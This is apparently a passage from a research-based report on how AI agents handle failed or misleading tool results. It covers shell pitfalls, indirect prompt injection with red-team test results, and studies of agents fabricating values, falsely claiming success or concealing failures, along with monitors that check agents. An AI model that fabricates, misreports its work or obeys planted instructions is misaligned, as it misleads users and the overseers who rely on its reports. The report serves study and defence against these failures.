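| The wrapper sends the request again | The service pays another $5 | The service finds the key and returns the stored result without paying |
| Total paid | $10 | $5 |

The key has to identify the intended refund, not the attempt. If the wrapper creates a new key for every call the model writes, the key prevents duplicate refunds from the wrapper's own retries but not from the model's. A key based only on the order number would block a legitimate second refund for another item. Combining the order number with an identifier for the user's request would work in the shopkeeper's case. The service must also save the key and the payment together, because if it pays and then crashes before saving the key, a retry would pay again.

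If the service doesn't support keys, the agent can look up the order's refunds before it retries. This is less reliable, since the first request may still be in progress when the agent looks.

### Shell commands

Shell commands can mislead an agent in similar ways. Suppose the shop has a command-line program called `shop`, and the agent counts late orders with this command:

`shop orders --late | wc -l`

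The vertical bar makes this a pipeline, which passes the output of `shop` to `wc -l` to count the lines. If the shop login has expired, `shop` fails and passes on nothing, so `wc` correctly counts zero lines. By default, a pipeline's exit code is that of its last command, according to the *Pipelines* page of GNU's Bash manual. The model therefore gets the number 0 and a success code, and may report that no orders were late. `shop` writes its error message to a separate channel, standard error, so the message reaches the model only if the wrapper captures that channel.

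Bash has an option called `pipefail` that makes a pipeline report failure if any of its commands fails. In *Add set -o pipefail*, Weeks asked for it to be added to POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, because most pipelines in scripts need every command to succeed. The request succeeded. But `pipefail` can raise false alarms. `grep` returns a failure code when it finds no match, so a pipeline that uses it to search for late orders would report failure in a month with none. The model needs the error text as well as the code to tell an empty result from a real error.

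A command that runs in the background presents the same problem as code 202. According to GNU's manual, its exit status is zero, whatever happens later. If an agent starts a backup this way, the zero doesn't mean that the backup succeeded.

The table shows other common problems.

| Command | What happens | What the model sees | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find /orders -name "*.csv" 2>/dev/null` | `find` can't open some folders, and the last part of the command discards its error messages | A list that looks complete, and a failure code if the wrapper returns it | Keeping error output and always returning the exit code |
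| `apt install imagemagick` | The installer asks whether to continue and waits for a keypress | Nothing, until the wrapper's time limit expires | An option that skips the question, or a wrapper that closes keyboard input so that the installer stops |
| `rm October orders.csv` | Without quotation marks, the shell treats the name as two files, `October` and `orders.csv`, and `rm` deletes both if they exist | No output and a success code | Quotation marks, or a file tool that takes the whole path as one value |
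| `for f in *.csv; do echo checked >> "$f"; done` | The folder has no CSV files, so the shell keeps `*.csv` as ordinary text and creates a file with that name | No output and a success code | The `nullglob` option, which removes a pattern that matches nothing |
| `cd /archive`, then `rm *.csv` in a separate call | The wrapper starts a new shell for each call, so `rm` deletes files from the original folder | No output and a success code | Full paths, and a wrapper that reports the current folder |
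| `shop refund 1041` | The program is logged in to a test shop, so no customer gets any money | "Refund created" | Output that names the account, and separate logins for test and live systems |

Some of these remedies have their own risks. build2's *bash style* guide recommends both `pipefail` and `nullglob`. But with `nullglob`, the command `cat *.csv` becomes plain `cat` in a folder without CSV files and waits for keyboard input. An option that answers "yes" to every question will also answer "yes" to warnings meant for a person.

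The folder and account problems arise because the command depends on something that doesn't appear in it. MCP's July 2026 version removed one source of this problem by ending sessions, which let a server remember earlier calls on the same connection. A server that manages a shopping basket, for example, should now return a `basket_id`, which the model includes in later calls. Anyone reading the log can then see which basket each call affected, although the model can still copy the wrong identifier.

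### Bug reports from three coding agents

*Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, a paper by Zhang, Dai and colleagues for the 2026 software engineering conference FSE, classifies 3,864 bugs that users reported in three coding agents: 2,343 in Claude Code, 1,192 in Codex and 329 in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The researchers started with 6,051 closed bug reports and excluded duplicates, obsolete problems and reports that didn't describe real defects. Two researchers checked the reports independently, with high agreement.

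About 67 per cent of the bugs stopped a feature from working properly. Another 17.9 per cent concerned usability, 7.6 per cent compatibility, 5.9 per cent performance and 1.7 per cent security. The researchers also assigned each bug a root cause.

| Root cause | Share of bugs (%) |
|---|---|
| APIs and integration with other software | 21.4 |
| Configuration and setup | 15.9 |
| User interaction and interface | 11.1 |
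| Operating system, shell or other environment | 10.5 |
| Model behaviour | 10.0 |
| Performance and resource limits | 8.1 |
| Running and parsing commands | 6.8 |
| Session state and context | 6.5 |
| Code and file handling | 5.6 |
| Permissions and security | 4.1 |

Most of the bugs were in the software around the model. The part that directs calls to tools and APIs accounted for 37.6 per cent, and the part that runs and monitors commands for 25.0 per cent. Only 6.4 per cent were in the part responsible for the model's reasoning and planning.

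Several of the faults described above appear in the data. Commands hung or ran longer than expected in 216 reports. Paths and folders were the root cause of 132 bugs. Terminal output was missing, cut short or corrupted in 66 reports, and in 151 a status message didn't match what had happened. In another 45, the agent claimed to have done something it hadn't. Zhang and colleagues found that many failures blamed on the agent came from hidden errors or missing feedback in earlier commands. They recommend that tools flag results that may be unreliable so that the model can pause, retry or ask.

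These figures don't show how often an agent fails, because the number of successful runs is unknown. They probably also understate the model's share of the faults. The researchers acknowledge that users tend to report problems that block their work but often tolerate or correct a poor answer. They also generally didn't count occasional model mistakes as bugs. Failures that no user noticed are missing, which matters most for unsignalled failures. The researchers inferred each bug's location from the reports without reproducing it. The data ends in December 2025, so later versions may have a different mix of faults.

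### Instructions in tool output

A tool can also mislead the agent by returning exactly what the service holds, if that text contains instructions. An order might include a customer's note, and a web page or file might contain directions written for someone else. Security researchers call it indirect prompt injection when somebody plants such text to redirect an agent.

The model may follow instructions in a tool's output because that output and the user's request reach it in the same prompt. Labels mark where each part came from, but no separate mechanism forces the model to treat the request as commands and the output as data. It has to learn that distinction in training, and it can get it wrong. It also cannot ignore every instruction in a tool's output, because MCP's error handling relies on the model following some of them, such as an instruction in an error message to use a different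 date format. The model has to judge whether an instruction helps with the user's task or replaces it.

Developers can add checks around the model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes software that scans text from web pages, files and tools for signs of prompt injection. If it finds any, it adds a warning to the prompt before the model reads the text. In auto mode, a classifier also checks the agent's actions before they run.

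Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test these protections in July 2026. The company ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each on Claude Code and Codex. A successful attack would have caused serious harm in real use, such as fraud or the theft of private data. Anthropic didn't have access to the scenarios.

| Agent and setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
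| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models, permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, automatic review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 19.03% |

Claude Code's resistance seems to have come mostly from the model, since almost no attacks succeeded even without auto mode. Automatic review made a much larger difference to Codex, where it cut successful attacks by more than two thirds.

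Zero successful attacks in 720 attempts doesn't rule out an occasional success. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. But repeated runs of the same scenario are not independent, and counting each of the 72 scenarios only once raises that limit to about 4 per cent. A new kind of attack could also succeed more often than any of those tested.

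The comparison between companies is also less certain than it looks from the numbers. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, and attacks developed against another company's model might have given different results. The overall rates combine tasks with text results and tasks in which the agent read browser screenshots, although success rates differed between the two. Both agents used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so the test left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of its automatic review after the test.

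## What agents notice and report when a tool fails

When an agent receives a failed or damaged result, it can report the problem, look for another way to do the task, or carry on as if the result were sound. Carrying on leads to two kinds of false report. In a fabrication, the agent states as fact a value that its tools did not return or that their results don't support, such as a delivery date for order 1058 when the shipment lookup has timed out. In a false success, the agent claims to have completed an action or task when it hasn't, for example by telling a shopkeeper that a refund is on its way after the payment service has refused it.

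Four experiments from autumn 2026 measured these behaviours by fault injection, which means causing a chosen tool failure to see how the agent responds. The researchers know exactly what the tool returned, so they can check the agent's statements against it.

### Noticing that something is wrong

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested agents on 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, in simulated systems for work such as managing files, trading shares and booking travel. Software between the agent and its tools caused at most one fault per trial and let later calls work normally. Three of the four types of fault produced an explicit error: a timeout, a tool that was no longer available and a renamed parameter. In the fourth, the call succeeded but returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number 20 to 60 per cent off or a list with an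 item missing.

Kraishan tested six models, which were versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 with and without extended reasoning. Another model, which wasn't told whether a fault had occurred, read one tool call, its result and the agent's next message, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials and dropped those in which the planned fault never happened, usually because the agent didn't call the affected tool.

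| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| A correct result | 306 | 26.8% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| A timeout error | 379 | 91.6% |
| An error for a missing tool | 273 | 91.2% |
| An error for a renamed parameter | 284 | 91.2% |

The three errors call for different responses (trying again, finding another tool, correcting the call), yet agents noticed them almost equally often, 91.3 per cent of the time overall. They seem to react to the error message itself. To catch a wrong value, an agent has to compare it with something else it knows, such as a tank's capacity when the reported amount of fuel exceeds it.

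The first row of the table makes the 58.8 per cent look worse. If agents would have raised a problem in 26.8 per cent of trials anyway, the wrong value prompted a reaction in only about 44 per cent of the others. But a share price that is 20 per cent too high may offer no clue, so even a careful person wouldn't have caught every case.

A wrong value had little effect on the final records. Kraishan compared the records at the end of each trial with those from a fault-free run by the same model. Even two fault-free runs matched only 63.3 per cent of the time, and trials with a wrong value matched 60.4 per cent of the time. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the figure, to 39.9 per cent. If the agent reads a wrong value but never writes it back, the error affects only what the agent tells the user, so a check of the records could pass even though the user got a false figure.

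These results come from only 24 tasks. The measure is based on what agents wrote, so an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it is counted as not having noticed. The judge agreed with a human reader on 86 per cent of 92 trials.

Other work also finds that agents are weakest at handling bad results. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) disturbed the tool descriptions, the user's request, the tool's output and the running environment for seven models, and found that disturbed output did the most harm. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) altered one value in an agent's first call after the agent had written it, for example changing London to Manchester in a weather lookup, so the agent could discover the change only from the result. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with older models, the error rate rose from 52.4 to 74.5 per cent. Where the altered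 call ran without an error, it rose by 44.7 percentage points.

### Building an answer on incomplete data

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) sorted agents' final answers into correct, fabricated and honest failure, because an agent can answer honestly without solving the task. They gave agents 30 multi-step tasks with real files, databases, a local web server and a restricted shell. Each task had an alternative route to the answer, so an agent could recover if it noticed the tool fault. The agents were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 5.5 graded their answers against known correct ones.

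Across 2,100 runs with a planned fault, 45.6 per cent of answers were correct, 17.3 per cent were fabricated and 37.1 per cent were honest failures. The results varied greatly with the type of fault.

| Fault | Correct (%) | Fabricated (%) | Honest failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data, with no error | 39.5 | 38.3 | 22.2 |
| Malformed data | 55.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| Permission denied | 6.6 | 15.3 | 78.1 |
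| Timeout | 60.0 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
| Login required | 33.3 | 13.2 | 53.4 |
| Locked database | 55.3 | 6.1 | 38.6 |

In one run, an agent had to add up a company's revenue. The tool returned half of the rows and reported no problem. The agent answered that the total "across all rows" was $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. It had added correctly and used only numbers from the tool, but it had assumed that it had all the rows.

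Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts bad data on first contact and builds an answer on it. They contrast it with another plausible explanation, that agents try repeatedly, run short of steps and then make something up. When faults were persistent, agents that repeated a visibly failed call three or more times fabricated 7.0 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent for those that repeated it at most once. In 554 of the 609 runs with partial or malformed data, agents repeated the faulty call at most once. The other 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating helps, and in this experiment a repeated call returned damaged data again. An agent would have needed a different check, such as counting the rows another way.

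A follow-up test kept the tool and the moment of failure the same and changed only the content of the result. Agents fabricated 35.2 per cent of answers after partial data, about 20 per cent after an empty result and 16.0 per cent after a refusal. For DeepSeek-V4, the rate fell from 25 per cent after partial data to zero after a refusal. For Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, it fell only from 37 to 33 per cent, so that model often made up an answer even when it had no data to misread.

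The 38.3 per cent in the table probably understates the danger of partial data, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for example when the result had only one row. Success rates are also a poor guide to this risk. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 62.9 per cent of answers right, not far behind DeepSeek-V4 at 67.6 per cent, but it fabricated 19.0 per cent of the time, compared with 5.5 per cent for DeepSeek-V4.

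### Failures with and without an error signal

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues gave models 1,024 questions with no way to find the correct answers. Each question is about one value from a fictional internal system, such as an account balance or a flight's status. The model has to call the tool, which never returns a usable value, so the only honest response is to report the failure. An answer counts as dishonest if it presents a value without a warning or gives a false reason for declining, such as a privacy policy that doesn't exist.

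The main results come from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to base its answer on the value the tool returned. They cover the 688 questions that the tool could answer, according to its description. They leave out the other questions because a model that said the tool didn't hold such data might have been right.

| What the tool returned | Status it reported | Dishonest answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
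| Server error | Error | 0.0 |
| Timeout | Error | 0.0 |
| A placeholder such as `[REDACTED]` | OK | 45.3 |
| Unreadable text such as `#Zx!!` | OK | 23.3 |
| Outdated data | OK | 18.6 |
| Data without the necessary field | OK | 14.0 |
| An empty result | OK | 8.1 |
| A response cut off before the value | OK | 3.5 |

Each row covers 86 questions. Overall, 14.1 per cent of answers were dishonest, and none of those came after a signalled failure. When the researchers removed the instruction to rely on the tool, the rate was still 10.2 per cent. When they used the prompts from three popular kits for building agents instead of their own, it ranged from 12.1 to 24.7 per cent, although two of those tests used a simpler procedure. Sethi and colleagues read the prompts of nine such kits and found that none included instructions for handling a tool error or an unusable result.

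The 45.3 per cent includes answers that repeat the damaged content as well as answers that invent a value. Invented values are far more dangerous, because a customer who reads "The current balance is #Zx!!" would see that something had gone wrong but might believe a balance of $4,182.30.

The definition matters even more in *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026), an earlier study of four older models from the GPT-4o and Llama 3 families. It reports that 56.6 per cent of 396 answers treated empty or damaged results as real data. But when the tool returned a null value, the study counted "there is no profile data available" as a fabrication. Many readers would call that reply a fair, if incomplete, description. Sethi's team found a dishonesty rate of only 8.1 per cent for empty results.

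When Singh added a line about privacy and data security to the prompt, invented policy refusals rose from 0.25 to 3.95 per cent of answers. Nine of the 15 cases involved medical records. These refusals can hide a broken tool for a long time because they look like caution to whoever runs the system.

### Errors the model can see but doesn't report

Language models sometimes claim success even when they can see that a tool has failed. Zhu, Xie and colleagues wrote 100 short scenarios for *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026). In each one, the model saw a user's request and an explicit error, such as a missing attachment, a crashed test program or a page that wouldn't load, and wrote one reply. Six models answered each scenario twice under each of three sets of instructions, and human annotators scored all 3,600 replies. Under ordinary instructions to be accurate and helpful, 22.8 per cent of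 replies claimed a success that hadn't happened, and 28.3 per cent included details the model couldn't have known.

Those errors were concentrated in two of the five equal groups of scenarios. One group forced the model to choose between fixed answers, and the other asked it to conceal the failure. The remaining groups were neutral, stressed urgency or mentioned the answer the user expected. In the first three models tested, the rate of false success was 85.0 per cent under forced choice and close to zero in the remaining groups. The overall rate for these models was 28.5 per cent, which implies that the rate for concealment was somewhat below 58 per cent.

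In the refund example, a forced choice might be "Did the refund go through? Answer only yes or no." If the tool timed out, neither answer is justified, but the agent can't say so in that format. A request for concealment is a different problem because the user may want to mislead someone else. The scenarios also differed between request types, which could explain part of the gap. Zhu and colleagues don't report having a second person score the same replies, so the reliability of the scoring is unknown.

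### Why the results differ

The four experiments' results on explicit errors differ, in large part because the tasks differed. Agents answered dishonestly after 0.0 per cent of explicit errors in one study, fabricated 15.3 per cent of answers after a denied permission in another, and falsely reported success 22.8 per cent of the time in a third. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to report one missing value and was free to say that it was missing. The agents with denied permissions had longer tasks, with other files and results they could use to guess, and some of them were weak. In the follow-up test with refusals, about half of the fabrications came from Llama 3.1 8B. In the third study, the false reports came mostly from requests that discouraged an honest answer. A reasonably capable model therefore usually reports an explicit error honestly, unless the request doesn't allow an honest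 answer.

Results for incomplete data differ even more. The figure was 3.5 per cent when the response was cut off before the requested number, which left an obvious gap. It rose to 38.3 per cent when half of the revenue rows were missing, because the remaining rows still added up to a believable total. An order list that stops after 100 of 240 entries can also still produce an answer, so the higher figure is the better guide for most lists and reports.

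Reasoning also appears to hurt in one study and help in another. In Kraishan's matched pairs, the versions with reasoning noticed faults 9.3 points less often than those without, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often and recovered about equally often. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from writing out their reasoning before each action, fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 per cent, and from 38 to 52 per cent with partial data. The share of correct answers didn't change.

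Kaynar's team took written reasoning away from the same models, whereas Kraishan compared separately trained reasoning and ordinary versions, and the ordinary versions could still write comments between calls. Kraishan's measure counts only what the agent wrote to the user, so it would miss any problem that a reasoning model noted only in its private reasoning. Of Kraishan's three pairs, only Qwen3 showed a clear difference in noticing. It's reasonable to conclude that some written reasoning protects against fabrication, but not that a reasoning model is the safer choice.

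Agents can also use reasoning to justify a false claim. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied customer-service agents without injecting faults and found the highest rate of false success in a reasoning model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The model tended to reason that the requested action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

### False reports in ordinary runs

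Advani's study shows that false success also occurs without laboratory faults. It covers 9,876 published runs by eight models on tau2-bench, a test in which agents handle simulated airline, shop and telephone customers. In 1,730 of those runs, the records were wrong at the end. The agent claimed success in 45 per cent of the airline failures and 48 per cent of the shop failures, but in only 3 per cent of the telephone failures. In the telephone tasks, the simulated customer could also see and change the state of the device, which may have exposed false claims. But only one set of tasks worked this way, so something else about it could explain the difference.

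The false-success rate ranged from 13 per cent of failed runs for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Across all runs, including successful ones, about 6 per cent ended in false success. Advani found these cases by searching the closing messages of failed runs for phrases such as "has been cancelled". This method might also count agents that made a real change but the wrong one, although human readers agreed with 92 of the 100 false-success labels they checked.

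Asking another model to spot false success worked badly. Given one false success and one real one, the best judge model rated the false one as more suspicious only 64 per cent of the time, when guessing would get 50 per cent. A simple classifier based on word patterns managed about 83 per cent. Reviewing the tenth of runs that the classifier rated most suspicious would catch 72 per cent of the false successes, though half of the flagged runs would be false alarms. Using the best judge's ratings instead would catch 13 per cent. The judges seem to have relied on confident closing messages, which the failed agents also wrote. But the classifier did much worse when it was trained on airline conversations and used on shop ones, or the reverse.

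An agent can also give a false answer when its tools work. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 questions that required a tool, in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Each tool returned a value that differed from what the model had probably learned in training, such as an unexpected share price. Another 250 questions needed no tool. The table shows five models' results on the 750 questions that did.

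| Model | Used the result correctly (%) | Made no call (%) | Ignored the result (%) | Added invented details (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.8 | 17.5 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 |

The last column understates fabrication because it covers only details added after a successful call. A model that skips the call and gives a share price from memory is counted under "made no call", but the user still receives a number that no tool returned. Calling tools more often does not solve the problem, as Llama 3.1 8B called a tool for 98 per cent of the questions that didn't need one and did not use many of the results.

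Some models even write as if they had used a tool when they had not. Soni excluded two small models from the main ranking because they made no valid calls, but several of their answers cited a tool as the source of plausible figures. In Gurram's study of 13 older models, agents reported results without running any call in 0 to 42.5 per cent of runs, depending on the model. Much of this happened because the wrapper let a model write a call and a final answer in the same reply, then accepted the answer and never ran the call. Running the call first would remove this cause.

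### Instructions and status fields

The simplest remedy is to ask the agent to be careful, but the results vary with the wording and the type of fault.

| Remedy | Study | What it measured | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefly check each result | Kraishan | Wrong values noticed | 60.6 | 59.6 |
| Never fabricate; report missing data | Kaynar and colleagues | Fabrication, all faults | 17.3 | 13.7 |
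| The same instruction | Kaynar and colleagues | Fabrication, partial data | 38 | 40 |
| Verify the result before answering | Sethi and colleagues | Dishonest answers | 14.1 | 6.5 |
| Status line | Sethi and colleagues | Dishonest answers | 14.1 | 0.9 |
| Don't claim anything unsupported | Zhu and colleagues | False success | 22.8 | 9.3 |
| Evidence contract | Zhu and colleagues | False success | 22.8 | 0.8 |

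The status line is a short addition to the prompt that requires the model to write either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before its answer. It must choose the second whenever the tool "did not return a usable value", and the instruction lists examples such as errors, empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text. On the 688 questions, 92 answers changed from dishonest to honest and one changed the other way.

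Sethi and colleagues argue that the status line works because it gives the model a permitted alternative to answering. An instruction to verify the result doesn't specify what the model should do if the check fails. The comparison fits that explanation, but the status line also describes bad results in more detail than a general warning does, which may contribute to its effect.

The same addition worked with the prompts of the three agent-building kits, but less completely. Dishonest answers fell from 28.3 to 6.1 per cent with CrewAI, from 13.4 to 3.6 per cent with LlamaIndex and from 12.1 to 5.8 per cent with smolagents. A wrapper can also read the line automatically. When the model declared a failure, the rest of its answer was honest more than 99 per cent of the time. A missing line is a warning, because the model fabricated in nearly half of the cases where it left the line out.

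The evidence contract is stricter and requires a reply to have four labelled parts: status, evidence, limitation and next action. For a refused refund, the status might be "not completed", the evidence "the payment service returned 'card expired'", the limitation "the customer has not received any money" and the next action "ask the customer for another card". The table shows the rate of false success for each model.

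| Model | Ordinary instructions (%) | Don't claim anything unsupported (%) | Evidence contract (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Ministral 8B | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5 | 20.5 | 2.0 |

A plain instruction was enough for some models but left others with high rates. The contract brought the rate down to 2 per cent or less for all six. The share of useful replies rose from 74.9 to 98.8 per cent, because an honest report with a next step is more helpful than a false one. The contract changes the wording, the rules and the layout together, so the experiment can't show which matters most.

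The failed instruction to check each result doesn't contradict these findings. The status line and the contract help a model report a problem that is visible in the tool's response. Kraishan's agents were in the middle of a longer task and had to discover that a normal-looking value was wrong, and the instruction gave them nothing to compare it with. That test also covered only the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5.

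For the same reason, a status line probably wouldn't have prevented the error in the revenue report. Half of the rows would look like a usable result to the model, so it would write `OK`. Neither experiment included partial lists like that. They also didn't include working tools, so nobody knows how often the two formats would lead a model to reject a good result. A developer could measure that by running the same prompt on routine lookups with known answers.

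### Checking answers against tool outputs

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor that compares the agent's final answer with what the tools returned. Most of the final check is ordinary code, in four steps:

1. It picks out the main values in the answer and looks for them in the tool outputs. If none appears, it objects.
2. If the answer contains no value that it can check, it asks the agent to restate the result.
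3. For sums, averages and counts, it repeats the calculation on the retrieved rows and objects if the result differs. This happens before any objection from the first step, so that a correct total doesn't count as invented merely because no tool returned it.
4. A language model checks whether the answer addresses the question the user asked.

An objection describes what seems wrong and gives the agent one chance to revise, but it doesn't block the answer. Once an error has appeared, a second model also reviews each of the agent's steps and may suggest a different approach.

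With the full monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 per cent and fabrication fell from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent. The two Llama models gained most. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less, but its rate of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points. Some of the improvement may come from the step-by-step advice, because the advising model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was stronger than any of the agents. Monitoring added an average of 6.4 model calls to runs of about 11 steps.

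The monitor would catch an agent that reported $90,000 in revenue when no tool output led to that figure, but it would accept the false total of $32,000 because the rows the agent received add up to it. With partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 per cent. The monitor never intervened in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data, since it acts only after an error and partial data doesn't produce one. To catch such cases, it would need information from outside the agent's results, such as the number of rows the file should contain.

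Code is also better suited to this check than a model's general opinion. An early version of the monitor asked a model whether each answer looked fabricated, and it raised 118 objections, 46 to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones. But rules alone don't guarantee a useful monitor. Gurram tested a monitor that withheld answers from suspicious runs and found that it did no better than withholding the same number at random.

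The figures of 0.0 and 45.3 per cent suggest fixing the problem outside the agent, by converting unsignalled failures into explicit errors before the model sees them. The tool's wrapper could return an error if a field contains `[REDACTED]` or the data lacks a required value. Sethi and colleagues propose this but haven't tested it. It should work for damage that a program can recognise, and for incomplete lists when the service provides the expected length.

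### Newer models

Most of these results come from small or older models. Nearly all of the evidence for the status line comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and half of the runs in the partial-data study used Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024. The most recent models in the four experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, were both in the study of visible failures, and they did worse than Llama 3.1 8B under ordinary instructions. This is possibly because stronger models follow instructions more closely, including an instruction to choose between two unjustified answers or to hide a failure.

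Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September, states that the model is less likely than its predecessors to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have completed tasks. It also describes the model as "less honest under pressure" than recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false when it judges the harm to be low. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra made most of their false claims in a similar situation.

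*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's card for the previous generation, Claude Mythos 5. According to the summary, Anthropic drew on 886 real internal sessions and identified six recurring patterns of failure. The model presented guesses as facts and skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort. These examples show that a very capable model can still make such errors, but not how often it does.

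OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". None of the four fault experiments included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, so these models could fabricate much less often after a tool failure than the models tested, especially when the error is visible. A large improvement is less likely with partial data, because even a more capable model can't tell that rows are missing if nothing in the result or the task reveals it.

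## Measuring whether an agent succeeds every time

Most tests of agents report an average success rate, such as 80 per cent. A shopkeeper who wants to delegate refunds also needs to know whether the failures follow a pattern. If the agent fails only on orders that shipped in two parcels, the shopkeeper can handle those and delegate the rest. If it fails unpredictably, one time in five on any order, somebody has to check every refund. The average also gives all failures the same weight, so an agent that stops and asks for help scores no better than one that pays the wrong customer.

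### pass@k and pass^k

Running each task several times can tell these situations apart. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, and its runs are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

For a whole benchmark, the tester calculates each figure for each task and then averages across tasks. The table compares two invented agents with the same average success rate of 80 per cent. The erratic agent has an 80 per cent chance of solving each task, while the steady agent always solves the same 80 per cent of tasks and never solves the rest.

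| Runs (k) | Erratic agent, pass@k | Erratic agent, pass^k | Steady agent, pass@k | Steady agent, pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 64% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 41% | 80% | 80% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 17% | 80% | 80% |

The steady agent either always succeeds at a given task or always fails, so one trial shows whether it can do the task. People can take over the tasks it fails, since rerunning them would waste money, and leave it to do the others with only light checking.

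One success by the erratic agent is weak evidence that its next run will succeed. People have to check all of its work, or let it make several attempts and keep a good one. Several attempts make sense for a programming task with reliable tests, because the programmer can throw away the failures, but much less sense for refunds, because a failed attempt may already have sent money to the wrong person. Pass@k is therefore usually the wrong measure for work that changes outside records.

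Real agents fall somewhere in between. Kraishan found that even two fault-free runs often left different records, which suggests that many agents are far from consistent.

Testers have to estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. The standard estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k test runs in which every run succeeded. If an agent succeeds in five of six runs and k is 4, there are 15 ways to choose four runs from the six. Five of them avoid the failed run, so the estimate is 5/15, or 33 per cent. Raising the observed success rate of 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48 per cent, but this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average. No formula can make up for too few runs, because an agent that fails on average once in 100 runs will get through six runs without a failure 94 per cent of the time.

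### Consistency on easy questions

The newest models have very high success rates on simple questions, but lower rates when they have to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that usually take a person a minute or two, such as counting mugs in a picture or following a formatting rule. The questions come in 136 families of four. Questions in a family test the same skill but differ in details such as names, word order or layout. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

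The strictest measure requires a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly on each of four runs, for a total of 16 correct answers. The table shows results at the highest reasoning effort tested.

| Model | One try (%) | Same question, four runs all correct (%) | Whole family, 16 runs all correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
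| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

GPT-6.2 Astra looks much like the steady agent. It answered a question correctly four times out of four in 97.5 per cent of cases, compared with the 91.5 per cent or so expected if its errors had fallen at random across questions and runs, because it mostly got the same questions wrong each time. Its score fell further when it also had to answer the three related questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's score fell a great deal even when it only had to answer the same question repeatedly. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest measure came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

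The results on related questions complicate the advice for a steady agent, because the tasks it always fails may not form a category that a person would recognise. Failing one question in a family was only weakly related to failing the others. Among the top 12 models, 61 to 85 per cent of the families with any failure had failures on just one question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although people who checked it found nothing unusual about it. A shopkeeper who tries an agent on one late order can't safely assume that it will handle a slightly different one.

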